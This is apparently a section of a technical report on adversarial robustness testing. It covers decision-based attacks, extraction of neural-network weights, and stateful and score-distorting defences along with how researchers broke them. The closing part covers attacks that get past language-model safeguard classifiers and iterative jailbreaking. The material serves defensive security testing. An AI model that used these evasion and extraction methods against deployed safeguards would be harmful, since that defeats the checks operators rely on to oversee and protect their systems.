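Adding a little random noise to each input is a simple change that defeats the standard decision-based attacks. If the noise makes 1 answer in 20 wrong, the chance that all ten answers in a bisection are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and one early mistake sends the attacker into the wrong half of the line. Estimating the direction is less of a problem because the errors partly average out. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formulas, an equally good estimate at this error rate takes only about 1.2 times as many queries.

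Experiments on MNIST confirmed that this much noise is enough to break HopSkipJump. The median distance, measured as the Euclidean distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels, was 0.006 without noise, 0.022 with 5% of answers changed at random, and 0.036 with 10%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer reduced the last two figures to 0.007 and 0.013.

The paper's own attack, PopSkipJump, stayed at 0.006 at all three noise levels. It used about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump at the 5% level, and fewer than half as many as the majority vote. PopSkipJump replaces bisection with a running estimate of where the boundary is and how noisy the answers are, and always makes the query it expects to be most informative. It uses the noise estimate to calculate how many random points it needs for the next direction.

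Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tried PopSkipJump on several published defences that randomise the input or the network. They found almost no extra robustness compared with the same network without the randomness. The defences did increase the number of queries an attack needed, which could reach a million at high noise levels. The reported distances make the attack look slightly better than it would be in practice, because the researchers moved each result onto the exact boundary before measuring it, using the model's true probabilities, which a real attacker would not have.

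Testers should be told if a system is random, even though a real attacker can often discover this by sending the same image several times. A tester who runs an unmodified HopSkipJump against a noisy system will probably see the attack fail and conclude that the model is robust. Chen and colleagues knew they were attacking a majority-vote defence, and their attack was still unstable until they made the bisection less precise.

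### Thresholds, architecture and weights

Chen and colleagues note that every decision-based attack needs the model's answers for inputs near the decision boundary. They suggest that a developer might hinder such attacks by having the model answer "unknown" when its confidence is low.

Answering "unknown" for scores between $-1$ and $1$ only moves the toy classifier's boundary. An attacker who starts from $(0, 0)$ and needs the answer "positive" must now reach a score of 1, so the nearest successful input is at a distance of 2.2 instead of 2. If "unknown" is good enough for the attacker, as with a filter that lets doubtful images through, the distance falls to 1.8. Either way, the attacker finds the new boundary by bisection without being told the threshold.

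Testers therefore need to know how the system handles uncertain inputs more than they need to know the exact threshold, because this handling determines which answers count as a success.

HopSkipJump doesn't use the weights, training loss, scores or architecture, so knowing them makes no direct difference to the attack. The target's architecture doesn't seem to matter much either. When Chen and colleagues attacked two quite different networks trained on CIFAR-10, the median distances after 5,000 queries were 0.21 and 0.18.

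Testers still need these details for other attacks, and some of the details can also make a decision-based attack more efficient. In the Biased Boundary Attack, the attacker trains a surrogate and uses its gradient to choose better random steps. Chen and colleagues say this significantly reduces the number of queries, provided the surrogate resembles the target.

### Attackers who learn from the answers

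The best settings for a decision-based attack, such as the step sizes and the number of random points, depend on the system under attack. Sitawarin and colleagues found that choosing these settings well usually shortened the perturbation by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by a factor of 15.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) let the attacker learn the settings by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. It tested targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries per image. Against an undefended model, the Biased Boundary Attack succeeded 5% of the time with its default settings and 100% of the time with learned ones. HopSkipJump succeeded 100% of the time with both.

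They then added a stateful defence, which judges each query together with earlier ones. If a query looked like part of an attack, the system returned its second-ranked label instead of its first. The attackers weren't told whether such a defence was present. HopSkipJump's success rate fell to 7% with default settings but recovered to 85% when the attacker learned new settings from the system's answers. Keeping the defence secret therefore protected the system mainly against attackers who didn't adapt.

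The defence did better once it could learn too, with attack success rates between 0% and 30%, depending on the attack and which side had trained last. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. When both sides learned at the same time, HopSkipJump's best success rate was 23%. Adversarial training helped much less. Without a stateful defence, it raised HopSkipJump's average distance after 5,000 queries from 0.41 to 0.75, but every attack still succeeded.

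There are three reasons to treat these success rates with caution. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues counted any Euclidean distance up to 3 as a success, and they acknowledge that such a threshold is arbitrary and that moving it can change the results widely. Their count of 5,000 queries leaves out those the attacker used to learn the settings. They also developed the defence that held up best.

### What the queries cost

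Counting queries can also overstate the danger. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that when a filter for malware or harmful images flags a query as bad, the operator may slow down or suspend the account, whereas a query that passes has little consequence for the attacker. HopSkipJump's random points lie on both sides of the boundary, so such a filter would flag roughly half of them.

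Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing attacks send many queries that would be flagged, which probably makes them ineffective against systems of this kind. They designed new attacks that send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, although some of these need significantly more queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* goes further by letting the attacker set any relative weight for flagged queries and total queries. A test of a filter should therefore report flagged queries separately from the total.

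Even a large number of queries may be practical. The 25,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' longest comparisons would take about 14 minutes at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that one bit of information per query was enough to get past two leading classifier systems that guard deployed language models. Getting past one took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, and getting past the other took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

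## Testing whether queries can reveal the model

Decision-based attackers need new queries for every image they attack. An attacker who extracts the model needs queries only for the extraction, and can then use the copy's gradients to build adversarial examples without querying the target again. If the extraction is accurate enough, the attacker has gone from black-box to white-box access, and the target loses any robustness that came from hiding its parameters.

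### Copies and recovered parameters

A functional copy is a model the attacker trains to give the same answers as the target. It may have a different architecture and completely different weights. Recovered parameters are the target's own, except for differences that never affect an answer, such as the order of the units in a layer.

A copy can agree with the target on nearly all ordinary inputs, yet attacks found on it can fail against the target. Suppose the target is the toy classifier with score $3a + 4b - 10$, and the copy's score is $a + b - 3$. Both label $(2, 2)$ "positive" and $(0, 0)$ "negative". Starting from $(2, 2)$, the nearest point on the copy's boundary is $(1.5, 1.5)$. The target's score there is 0.5, so its label is still "positive" and the attack fails. A functional copy is therefore only a surrogate, and attacks found on it must still transfer to the target.

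*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) distinguishes attacks that match a model's accuracy on a task from attacks that reproduce its predictions, including the wrong ones. An attacker looking for adversarial examples needs the second kind, because adversarial examples are inputs that the model gets wrong.

How often a copy agrees with the original model also depends on the inputs used to compare them. In one experiment in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, the attackers' copy of a spam filter agreed with the original on 100% of randomly generated inputs but only 87.2% of realistic ones.

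### Extracting the toy classifier

An attacker who knows that the toy score is a weighted sum plus a constant, and who can see scores, needs three queries:

$$f(0,0) = -10, \qquad f(1,0) = -7, \qquad f(0,1) = -6$$

The first answer is the constant. The second exceeds it by 3, the weight on $a$, and the third exceeds it by 4, the weight on $b$. A fourth query, $(1, 1)$, can test the assumption that the score is a simple weighted sum. Any answer other than $-3$ would disprove it.

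With decisions only, the attacker bisects along each axis, starting from $(0, 0)$. The label changes at $a = 10/3$ on the first axis and at $b = 10/4$ on the second. The score is zero at both points, so for unknown weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and an unknown constant $c$:

$$\tfrac{10}{3}w_1 + c = 0, \quad \tfrac{10}{4}w_2 + c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_1 = -\tfrac{3}{10}c, \quad w_2 = -\tfrac{4}{10}c$$

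The label at $(0, 0)$ is "negative", so $c$ must be negative. The attacker can't learn its size from the labels, because $0.3a + 0.4b - 1$ and $3a + 4b - 10$ always give the same label. The attacker doesn't need to know the size, since multiplying the whole score by a positive number doesn't move the boundary.

The whole extraction takes about 20 queries, at ten per crossing. HopSkipJump used about 30 queries on this classifier to find a single adversarial input, which wasn't the nearest one. After extraction, the attacker can calculate an almost perfect adversarial example for any input without more queries.

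### From equations to neural networks

Simple commercial models were nearly as easy to extract in 2016. Logistic regression computes a score like the toy classifier's and converts it into a probability with a fixed formula. An attacker who sees the probability can reverse the formula and solve for the weights, which takes $d + 1$ queries for a model with $d$ inputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* describes extracting a handwritten-digit classifier that the researchers had trained on Amazon's service. The attack took 650 queries and cost seven cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

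Neural networks were harder to extract because their equations have no direct solution, so the researchers trained a copy to reproduce the target's probabilities. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries gave 99.96% agreement on test data. The researchers also tested returning only labels as a countermeasure. Extracting two-class linear models then took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as before but still a small number.

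Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tried to recover the exact weights of larger networks. They used the fact that many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, with a constant slope except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off.

Suppose a network has one such unit and outputs $2\max(0,\, 3a + 4b - 10)$. An attacker who starts at $(0, 0)$ and increases $a$ sees an output of zero until $a = 10/3$, after which the output rises by 6 for every unit of $a$. Just past this kink, the output also rises by 8 for every unit of $b$. The ratio of 6 to 8 gives the weights, 3 and 4, up to a common factor, and the position of the kink then gives the constant.

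In a larger network, all the other units contribute to the slope too, but they contribute equally on both sides of the kink. Subtracting one slope from the other removes them. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in slope along input $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight from that input to the unit that switched, then:

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\Delta_i} = \frac{w_k}{w_i}$$

The attacker repeats this at other kinks until they have every unit in the first layer. They can then compute that layer's outputs themselves and treat the second layer as the new first one. Errors grow from one layer to the next. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which prevented recovery of the third until the researchers added a step to refine the weights.

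The ratios don't reveal a unit's sign, which determines the side of its kink on which it is active. In the general case, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a faster way to find the signs. It took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

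These attackers saw the network's raw outputs at 64-bit precision and could submit any numbers as inputs. They also knew the architecture, but keeping it secret gives little protection. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, each unit in a layer takes input from one small patch of the image and has zero weight on everything else. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works out the patch size, the spacing between patches and the other design choices from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the recovered weights. On one small network, full extraction took about 1.5 million queries. Working out the architecture used about 214,000 of those queries and 17 seconds of computing.

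### Extraction from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes but can still trace the decision boundary. In a piecewise-linear network, the boundary consists of flat pieces and usually bends where a unit switches. By following the boundary from bend to bend, the attacker can collect enough points to work out where each unit switches.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that could in theory recover an equivalent network this way. The attack had to guess the signs, and its running time grew exponentially. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) removed the guessing and tested their method on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters. They estimated that the earlier attack would have needed $2^{256}$ steps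 on that network.

That experiment shows that the labels contain the information, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to extract it. When the researchers attacked each layer, they assumed they had already recovered all the earlier ones perfectly. They calculated the boundary's direction from the network's real weights instead of measuring it with queries, and they left out a sorting step that would have taken weeks.

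*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) adds that a unit that is active for almost every input hardly ever produces a bend, and that finding such a bend becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. Even one such unit can stop the attack unless the attacker recovers its weights another way.

The first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks came in September 2026. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only queries to attack four networks trained on small pictures of digits or clothes, each with only 16 units per hidden layer. The attack recovered every unit except those active on at most 1% of random inputs.

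| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | 3.0 million |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 4,020 parameters, two hidden layers | 370,000 |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | About 13,500 parameters, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | About 14,100 parameters, six hidden layers | 106 billion |

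Extraction took far more queries when the scores were hidden. The first attack in the table used about 30 queries per parameter and the third about 390,000. Most of the queries went to measuring the boundary's direction on both sides of each bend, which took roughly 265,000 queries per bend. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute, the 5.3 billion queries would take 5.6 years. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, they would cost about $530,000.

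An attacker who only wants adversarial examples would usually do better with a decision-based attack. At 25,000 queries per image, 5.3 billion queries are enough to attack about 210,000 images. Label-only extraction would therefore make sense only for someone who has an enormous number of images to attack or wants the model for another reason.

The extracted networks agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise inputs. Agreement on real pictures might be lower, because units that are rarely active on noise could be active more often on pictures.

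### Larger models

Deployed language models are much larger than any network in the table, and the best-known attack on them recovered a single layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary paid access to extract the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next piece of text. They also found the exact width of the internal state in gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000.

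So queries have revealed real weights and an unpublished design detail from commercial models. This is much less than white-box access, because the attackers would also have needed every earlier layer to compute gradients through the whole model.

Functional copying works on much larger models than exact recovery does. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) tested it on text classifiers built on language models such as GPT and BERT. With no defence, they could build a copy of similar accuracy using 5% as many queries as the original had training examples. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer from the copy to the original, though.

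### A defence built into the training loss

TraintoDefend is a 2025 defence by Kurian and Aysu that alters the training loss to make extraction harder. It provides unusually direct evidence about what attackers gain from knowing a training loss. The developer adds a penalty that pushes chosen pairs of units in one layer towards similar weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \lVert W_i - W_j \rVert_2^2$$

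Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $W_i$ is the list of weights into unit $i$, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kurian and Aysu expected similar units to switch on and off together. An attacker measuring the change in slope would then get a mixture of two units' weights and be unable to separate them. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected models within 48 hours.

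In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues showed that the defence had worked for a different reason. They examined the kinks that the existing attack found in six protected networks and checked whether small steps across them switched several units at once. This never happened with the three smallest step sizes. With the next size up, it happened 15 times in about 300,000 trials on one network and never on the others, so the attacker's measurements were clean.

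The attack was failing at a later step, when it sorted the measurements by unit. The old sorting rule assigned two measurements to the same unit if enough of their weights matched, and for images of 784 pixels, ten matches were enough. For example, a rule that requires two matches would merge units with weights $(3, 4, 5)$ and $(3, 4, 6)$, but a rule that compares all three weights would not. The old rule mixed up every first-layer unit in the four protected networks that Wu and colleagues checked for sorting errors, but it made no such errors on ordinary networks.

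Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares all the available weights together, as well as the units' constants. Recovery of the protected layer rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with a relative error of at most about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. They did not extract the remaining layers, but Kurian and Aysu had recommended protecting only the first layer, reasoning that attackers must get through it before reaching the others.

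Wu and colleagues knew where to look because they knew about the altered loss. Someone who knows that the developer has made the units' weights similar has good reason to suspect any step that tells units apart by their weights. Attackers without this information would have seen only that a standard attack had stopped working.

The disclosed loss does not account for the whole break, however. Kurian and Aysu had also released their code and protected models, and Wu and colleagues used those models' weights to find out which step was failing. Nobody has given the same task to a second team that didn't know the loss. The new sorting rule also doesn't use the loss, the pairs or the penalty's strength. An attacker could have invented it to improve the old attack, and anyone can now run it without knowing how the target was trained. Keeping the loss secret would probably have delayed the break,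 but a test team that didn't know the loss might well have reported 0% recovery as evidence of security.

### Other defences against extraction

Attackers have also adapted to simpler defences, such as rounding the outputs, which hides the small differences that reveal a slope. If the toy classifier rounds its scores to the nearest ten, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ both return $-10$ and the weight on $a$ appears to be zero. But $(1000, 0)$ returns 2,990, which is 3,000 higher, so the weight must be close to 3. Wu and colleagues describe an attack on real networks that likewise gets around rounding by measuring slopes over wider intervals.

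Adding independent random noise to each answer also mostly just increases the number of queries an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues show that for a linear model, this number is inversely proportional to the squared error the attacker will accept, so reducing the typical error by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many queries. They argue that a good defence should instead choose how to change its answers according to the queries it receives.

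*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence against functional copying. When a series of queries looks threatening, the system returns altered probabilities designed to make a copy trained on them worse. The paper tests the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and uses two adaptive attacks to try to reconstruct the original probabilities. But it assumes that the attacker will train the copy with one of two common loss functions. An attacker who has read about the defence could choose a different one, so a test team should try that as well.

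### Does disclosure make extraction possible?

A developer might accept that test attackers need to know the architecture and training loss, but worry that publishing these details would let outsiders extract the model. How much the details help depends on the extraction attack.

| Attack | Architecture | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solving equations for a simple model | Needed, but the attacker can guess | Not used |
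| Recovering a network of ReLUs | Needed, but queries revealed it for small convolutional networks | Not used |
| Breaking TraintoDefend | Assumed known | Helped in designing the attack, not needed to run it |
| Training a functional copy | Optional, may help | Not needed |

An attacker can use one set of queries to test every guess about a simple model's type. When the 2016 researchers attacked Amazon's service, they didn't know how the company prepared its inputs or handled missing values. They tried one assumption after another and kept those that produced a matching model.

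The training loss makes no difference to most of these attacks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov note that their results don't depend on how the network's weights were chosen. A network trained with an unusual loss still has kinks, which an attacker can use to recover the weights. The exception is a loss designed to interfere with extraction, because publishing it discloses the defence.

The type of unit matters more. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered piecewise linearity the only assumption fundamental to their attack. But a developer can't expect to protect a network by keeping its ReLUs secret, since they are one of the first things an attacker would try. Access to scores affects the attacker's workload much more than any of the details in the table.

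### Testing a claim that a secret is safe

A claim that "the model cannot be extracted" needs a threat model too. The developer should say which secret is supposed to stay hidden and what would count as extracting it. For a robustness test, the most useful measure is how well adversarial examples built on the extracted model work against the target.

Suppose adversarial examples succeed 90% of the time when the attacker has the real weights, 85% when they use an extracted model, and 40% when they use a surrogate trained without queries. Hiding the weights would then do very little to protect the system from people who can query it. If the extracted model had given 42% instead, the queries would have barely helped the attacker. Measuring how often the extracted model's labels match the real model's wouldn't reliably distinguish these cases.

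The test team should know everything except the secret. They should also have practice models that the developer has trained in the same way, and those models' weights. Wu and colleagues found the flaw in TraintoDefend by looking inside protected models to see which step of the attack was failing. A team that can see only that the whole attack fails may never discover that one sorting rule is the cause.

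The team should also run the same attack on an undefended model of the same size. Exact extraction has worked only on fairly small networks, so we would expect it to fail on a large one with or without a defence. The team can test a smaller version that the attack can extract when undefended, then add the defence and see what changes. They should report how many units they recover in each layer, because an attack that recovers most of a network may need only a small improvement to recover the rest.

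Shortcuts such as reading the boundary's direction from the weights are acceptable at this stage. If the attack fails even with them, the evidence for the defence is stronger. If it succeeds, the team has found a weakness and should repeat the attack with real queries to learn how hard it would be to exploit.

The final test should use the interface that customers get. The exact attacks assume that attackers can submit inputs with many decimal places, whereas an image service may accept only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. That restriction could make extraction much harder, but the developer would lose this protection by offering a more precise interface.

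If the attack still fails, the team should report how many queries it used and compare that with the number successful attacks have needed elsewhere. Ito and colleagues needed 5.3 billion queries to extract an undefended network of about 13,500 parameters from its labels, so a team that stops after ten million queries on a similar network has learned almost nothing about the defence.

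## Choosing what responses reveal and how many queries to allow

After receiving the developer's documents, an attacker learns a little more about the system from each response. Attackers have used responses to recover hidden preprocessing, thresholds and even whole networks. A threat model should therefore state what each response contains and how many responses an attacker can collect.

The number of possible answers limits what one answer can reveal. An answer of "blocked" or "allowed" gives at most one bit of information. A label from ten classes gives at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, and a label from 1,000 classes gives at most about 10. Most answers give much less, because the attacker could have predicted them. But an attacker can combine information from many queries, and the AI Security Institute got past two commercial classifier systems with one bit per query.

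### Scores, labels and refusals

| Response | What an attacker learns | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | Whether a small change helped, even if the label stayed the same | Nothing |
| Top label | Which side of the decision boundary an input lies on | A way to spot doubtful answers and check them by hand |
| "Blocked" or "allowed" | One bit per query | The reason for a refusal, and so the chance to fix the problem |
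| Randomised answers | The same as without the randomness, but over more queries | Some correct answers, and getting the same answer twice |

Hiding the scores slows attackers down, but the size of the slowdown depends on the attack. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran two versions of NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. On CIFAR-10, the median attack took 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels only. On ImageNet, the median attack took 10,213 queries with scores, but fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000.

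Much of the protection that hiding scores seems to give in these results comes from using a poor label-only attack. Hiding them made the attack three times as long on small images and about ten times as long, or more, on large ones. But HopSkipJump, which was designed for labels, took a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet. The comparison isn't exact, because HopSkipJump's budget limited the Euclidean distance and NES's limited the largest pixel change. Hiding scores does much more to slow model extraction.

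Random noise directly reduces accuracy. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested a defence that adds noise to each image before classifying it. At its two noise levels, the network misclassified 2.6% and 4.2% of the photographs it had classified correctly without noise.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

Fu and colleagues' own defence, DLD, keeps every label but distorts the scores. It targets attacks that work by reducing the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's, until it reaches zero and the label changes. The Square Attack, for example, makes a random change to the image and keeps it if the margin falls.

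DLD divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. Let $b$ be the start of the interval that contains the true margin, and $r$ the distance from $b$ to the true margin. The system reports one of two values:

$$m_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad m_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h\,r$$

Here $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each interval consists of narrow stripes that alternate between the two formulas. With the settings in the paper, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, an attacker who is making steady progress would see this:

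| True margin | Formula used | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | High | 9.90 |
| 8.8 | Low | 6.96 |
| 8.7 | High | 9.69 |
| 8.6 | Low | 7.02 |
| 5.9 | Low | 0.03 |

The attacker keeps the change that brings the reported margin down to 6.96. It then rejects the changes with reported margins of 8.7 and 8.6 because they look worse, and it can make no further progress unless a single change takes the true margin below 6.

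Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 2,500 queries each. Under the ordinary Square Attack, one network's robust accuracy was 1.6% without a defence and 72.3% with DLD. An earlier defence of this kind, AAA-linear, did about as well, at 73.4%. But AAA-linear makes an attacker's progress look like failure within each interval, so an attacker who gets stuck can look for higher margins instead. When attackers did this, robust accuracy fell to 22.2%. With DLD, it was still 71.9% under the same tactic, and the lowest figure under any of the four tactics tested was 60.9%.

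That 60.9% is weak evidence because it comes from a very inefficient tactic, which sometimes accepts changes that seem to make things worse. Even the undefended network kept 58.1% robust accuracy against it.

A more serious problem is that an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can recover the true margin from the reported one. The low formula never gives a value above $b + h\tau$, and the high formula never gives one below it, so the attacker can tell which formula the system used and reverse it. For example, a reported 6.96 lies in the interval that starts at 6. It is 0.96 above the start, which is less than $h\tau = 1.8$, so the system used the low formula. Then $r = (1.8 - 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8$, and the true margin is $6 + 2.8 = 8.8$. The attacker can do this for every answer and run the ordinary Square Attack on the true margins, as if there were no defence.

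None of the four tactics does this. Fu and colleagues say that the attacker can't tell which formula applies, but that is true only while the constants stay secret, and an attacker could probably estimate them from the jumps in the reported margin as an image gradually changes. A test team that had the formulas and constants would have a good chance of noticing the problem before running any attack. A team that knew only that the scores were "perturbed" might well report 60.9%.

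Even if nobody could reverse the distortion, an attacker could ignore the scores and use only the labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DLD "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks. It can't protect a model better than removing the scores would, so its only advantage is that honest users still get some scores. Those scores may not be very useful. A true margin of 5.9 means the model rates its top class about 365 times as likely as the runner-up, but the reported margin of 0.03 makes the two look almost equally likely.

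### Judging queries together

A stateful defence limits what attackers can learn from a series of answers. Most query-based attacks send many almost identical images, which honest users rarely do, so a system that stores earlier queries can detect these attacks.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first such defence. They trained a small network, called a similarity encoder, to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for shifted, rotated or brightened copies of the same image. The system compares each new query's list with the 50 most similar lists from the same account's earlier queries, and bans the account if their average distance from the new list is below a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the ordinary training images.

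This doesn't prevent attacks, but it makes attackers use up accounts. The table shows averages for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. In the last two rows, attackers used a second network to disguise each query, so that it looked different to the encoder but usually kept its label.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
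| Boundary Attack, disguised | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| NES, disguised | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

Chen, Carlini and Wagner considered whether attackers could learn the secret encoder from the bans. They calculated that each banned account would reveal about 5.6 bits of information, so learning the encoder would probably take thousands of accounts. They also suggested delaying each ban so that attackers couldn't tell from its timing which query had triggered it.

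The main weakness of checking each account separately is that attackers may be able to create new accounts cheaply. Li and colleagues therefore designed Blacklight to compare each query with those from all accounts, and to reject suspicious queries without banning anyone. They argue that bans would do too much harm to honest users flagged by mistake, and that giving attackers misleading answers takes much more computation and record-keeping than rejecting their queries.

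Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then hashes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for large images), turning each run into a number that nobody can feasibly reverse. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 of these numbers, and Blacklight keeps 50 as the image's fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of the numbers in its fingerprint match those of an earlier query.

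The hash function also uses a random value called a salt, which is the only thing Li and colleagues kept from their best-informed attackers. This secret is easy to replace, because the system draws a new salt whenever it clears its records. None of the five attacks they tried succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker who stopped after each rejection and waited for the records to be cleared could succeed eventually, but with daily clearing the fastest attack would take about three years.

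### Learning the threshold from rejections

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, broke both of these defences and two others. Their attackers only needed to know how different two queries had to be to avoid rejection, and they could learn this from which queries the system accepted or rejected. They didn't try to learn the encoder or the salt.

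Suppose the toy classifier rejects any query within 0.3 of an earlier one. HopSkipJump normally queries points 0.01 from the boundary, and the system would reject them all. An attacker who tries wider spacings finds that queries 0.2 apart are rejected and queries 0.4 apart are accepted. They then query the four points 0.4 away from the boundary point at $(3.33, 0)$, replacing any that fall too close to an earlier query. The labels are the same as before, so the estimated direction is still $(0.5, 0.5)$. The wider spacing loses no accuracy here because the boundary is straight, but it makes the estimate rougher on a real network, whose boundary bends.

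Feng and colleagues applied this to each part of an attack that sends similar queries. To estimate a gradient, the attacker uses bisection to find the smallest noise level that the system accepts, typically sending 20 queries at each of ten levels, and redraws any point that the system rejects. The attacker also looks for the smallest step that the system accepts, and stops bisecting towards the boundary once successive queries are too close together.

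They adapted six attacks in this way, without telling the attackers which defence, if any, was running. The table shows results against Blacklight, including the average number of queries per successful attack. The three attacks in the table all had a 0% success rate in their original form. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches over directions.

| Adapted attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
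| NES, with scores | 99%, 1,540 queries | 100%, 10,551 queries |
| HopSkipJump | 82%, 1,615 queries | 50%, 27,620 queries |
| SurFree | 81%, 145 queries | 93%, 1,006 queries |

Without a defence, NES typically takes about 900 queries on CIFAR-10, so the attack needed less than twice as many queries against Blacklight. At the prices online services charged, the extra queries cost between less than $1 and about $18 per adversarial example.

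Breaking the defence that bans accounts took less ingenuity. An attacker can send the same image repeatedly until the account is banned, then send it from a second account. If the second account is not banned, the system keeps separate records for each account, and the attacker can spread an ordinary attack across several of them. The six attacks used between 2 and 21 accounts, including the one banned in this check. The Boundary Attack used 14, compared with 288 in the original paper, but Feng and colleagues accepted any wrong label, whereas the original test required a specific one.

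Changing Blacklight's settings didn't help much. When Feng and colleagues raised its threshold so that it also rejected queries that were less alike, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attackers spread their queries further apart. When Blacklight ran together with another detector, the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

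They also considered returning random labels for suspicious queries, so that attackers couldn't tell when they had been caught. But then anyone who sends the same unaltered photograph twice may get a wrong label the second time, which is an adversarial example with no perturbation.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks a detector of this type can catch for a given rate of false alarms, so defenders can't avoid the trade-off by choosing a better threshold. The limits depend partly on what honest users send. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which a similarity detector may flag as an attack because they are nearly identical.

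Test attackers should therefore know how the detector measures similarity, which queries it compares, when it clears its records, and what it does when it finds a match. Li and colleagues gave their strongest attackers all this, but the attacks they built from it didn't use rejections as a source of information. The developer should also disclose the threshold. If it were hidden, a competent team would probably need a few hundred more queries, and a less competent one might report that the defence had held. The salt can stay secret, since Feng and colleagues' attack works without it.

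### Is concealment a defence or a delay?

The same choices arise for language-model safeguards. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on a layered safeguard succeeded 71% of the time when responses revealed which component had blocked a request, and 33% when attackers had to transfer an attack without that signal. They recommend making all refusals look alike. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that attackers succeeded 97% of the time when they knew which embedding model the defender used to measure how similar two texts are, and 89–91% when they didn't.

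The first comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of the signal, because the more successful attack also used about 34 times as much compute. The second isolates it better and shows a much smaller effect.

The two kinds of concealment also differ in how long they last. An embedding model's identity is a single fact, and once it leaks, the attacker has it permanently. In this case, knowing it made a difference of only six to eight percentage points. Uniform refusals keep removing information from every answer even after the attacker has read about the policy, so a developer can describe them fully to a test team, or even publish them, without losing any protection.

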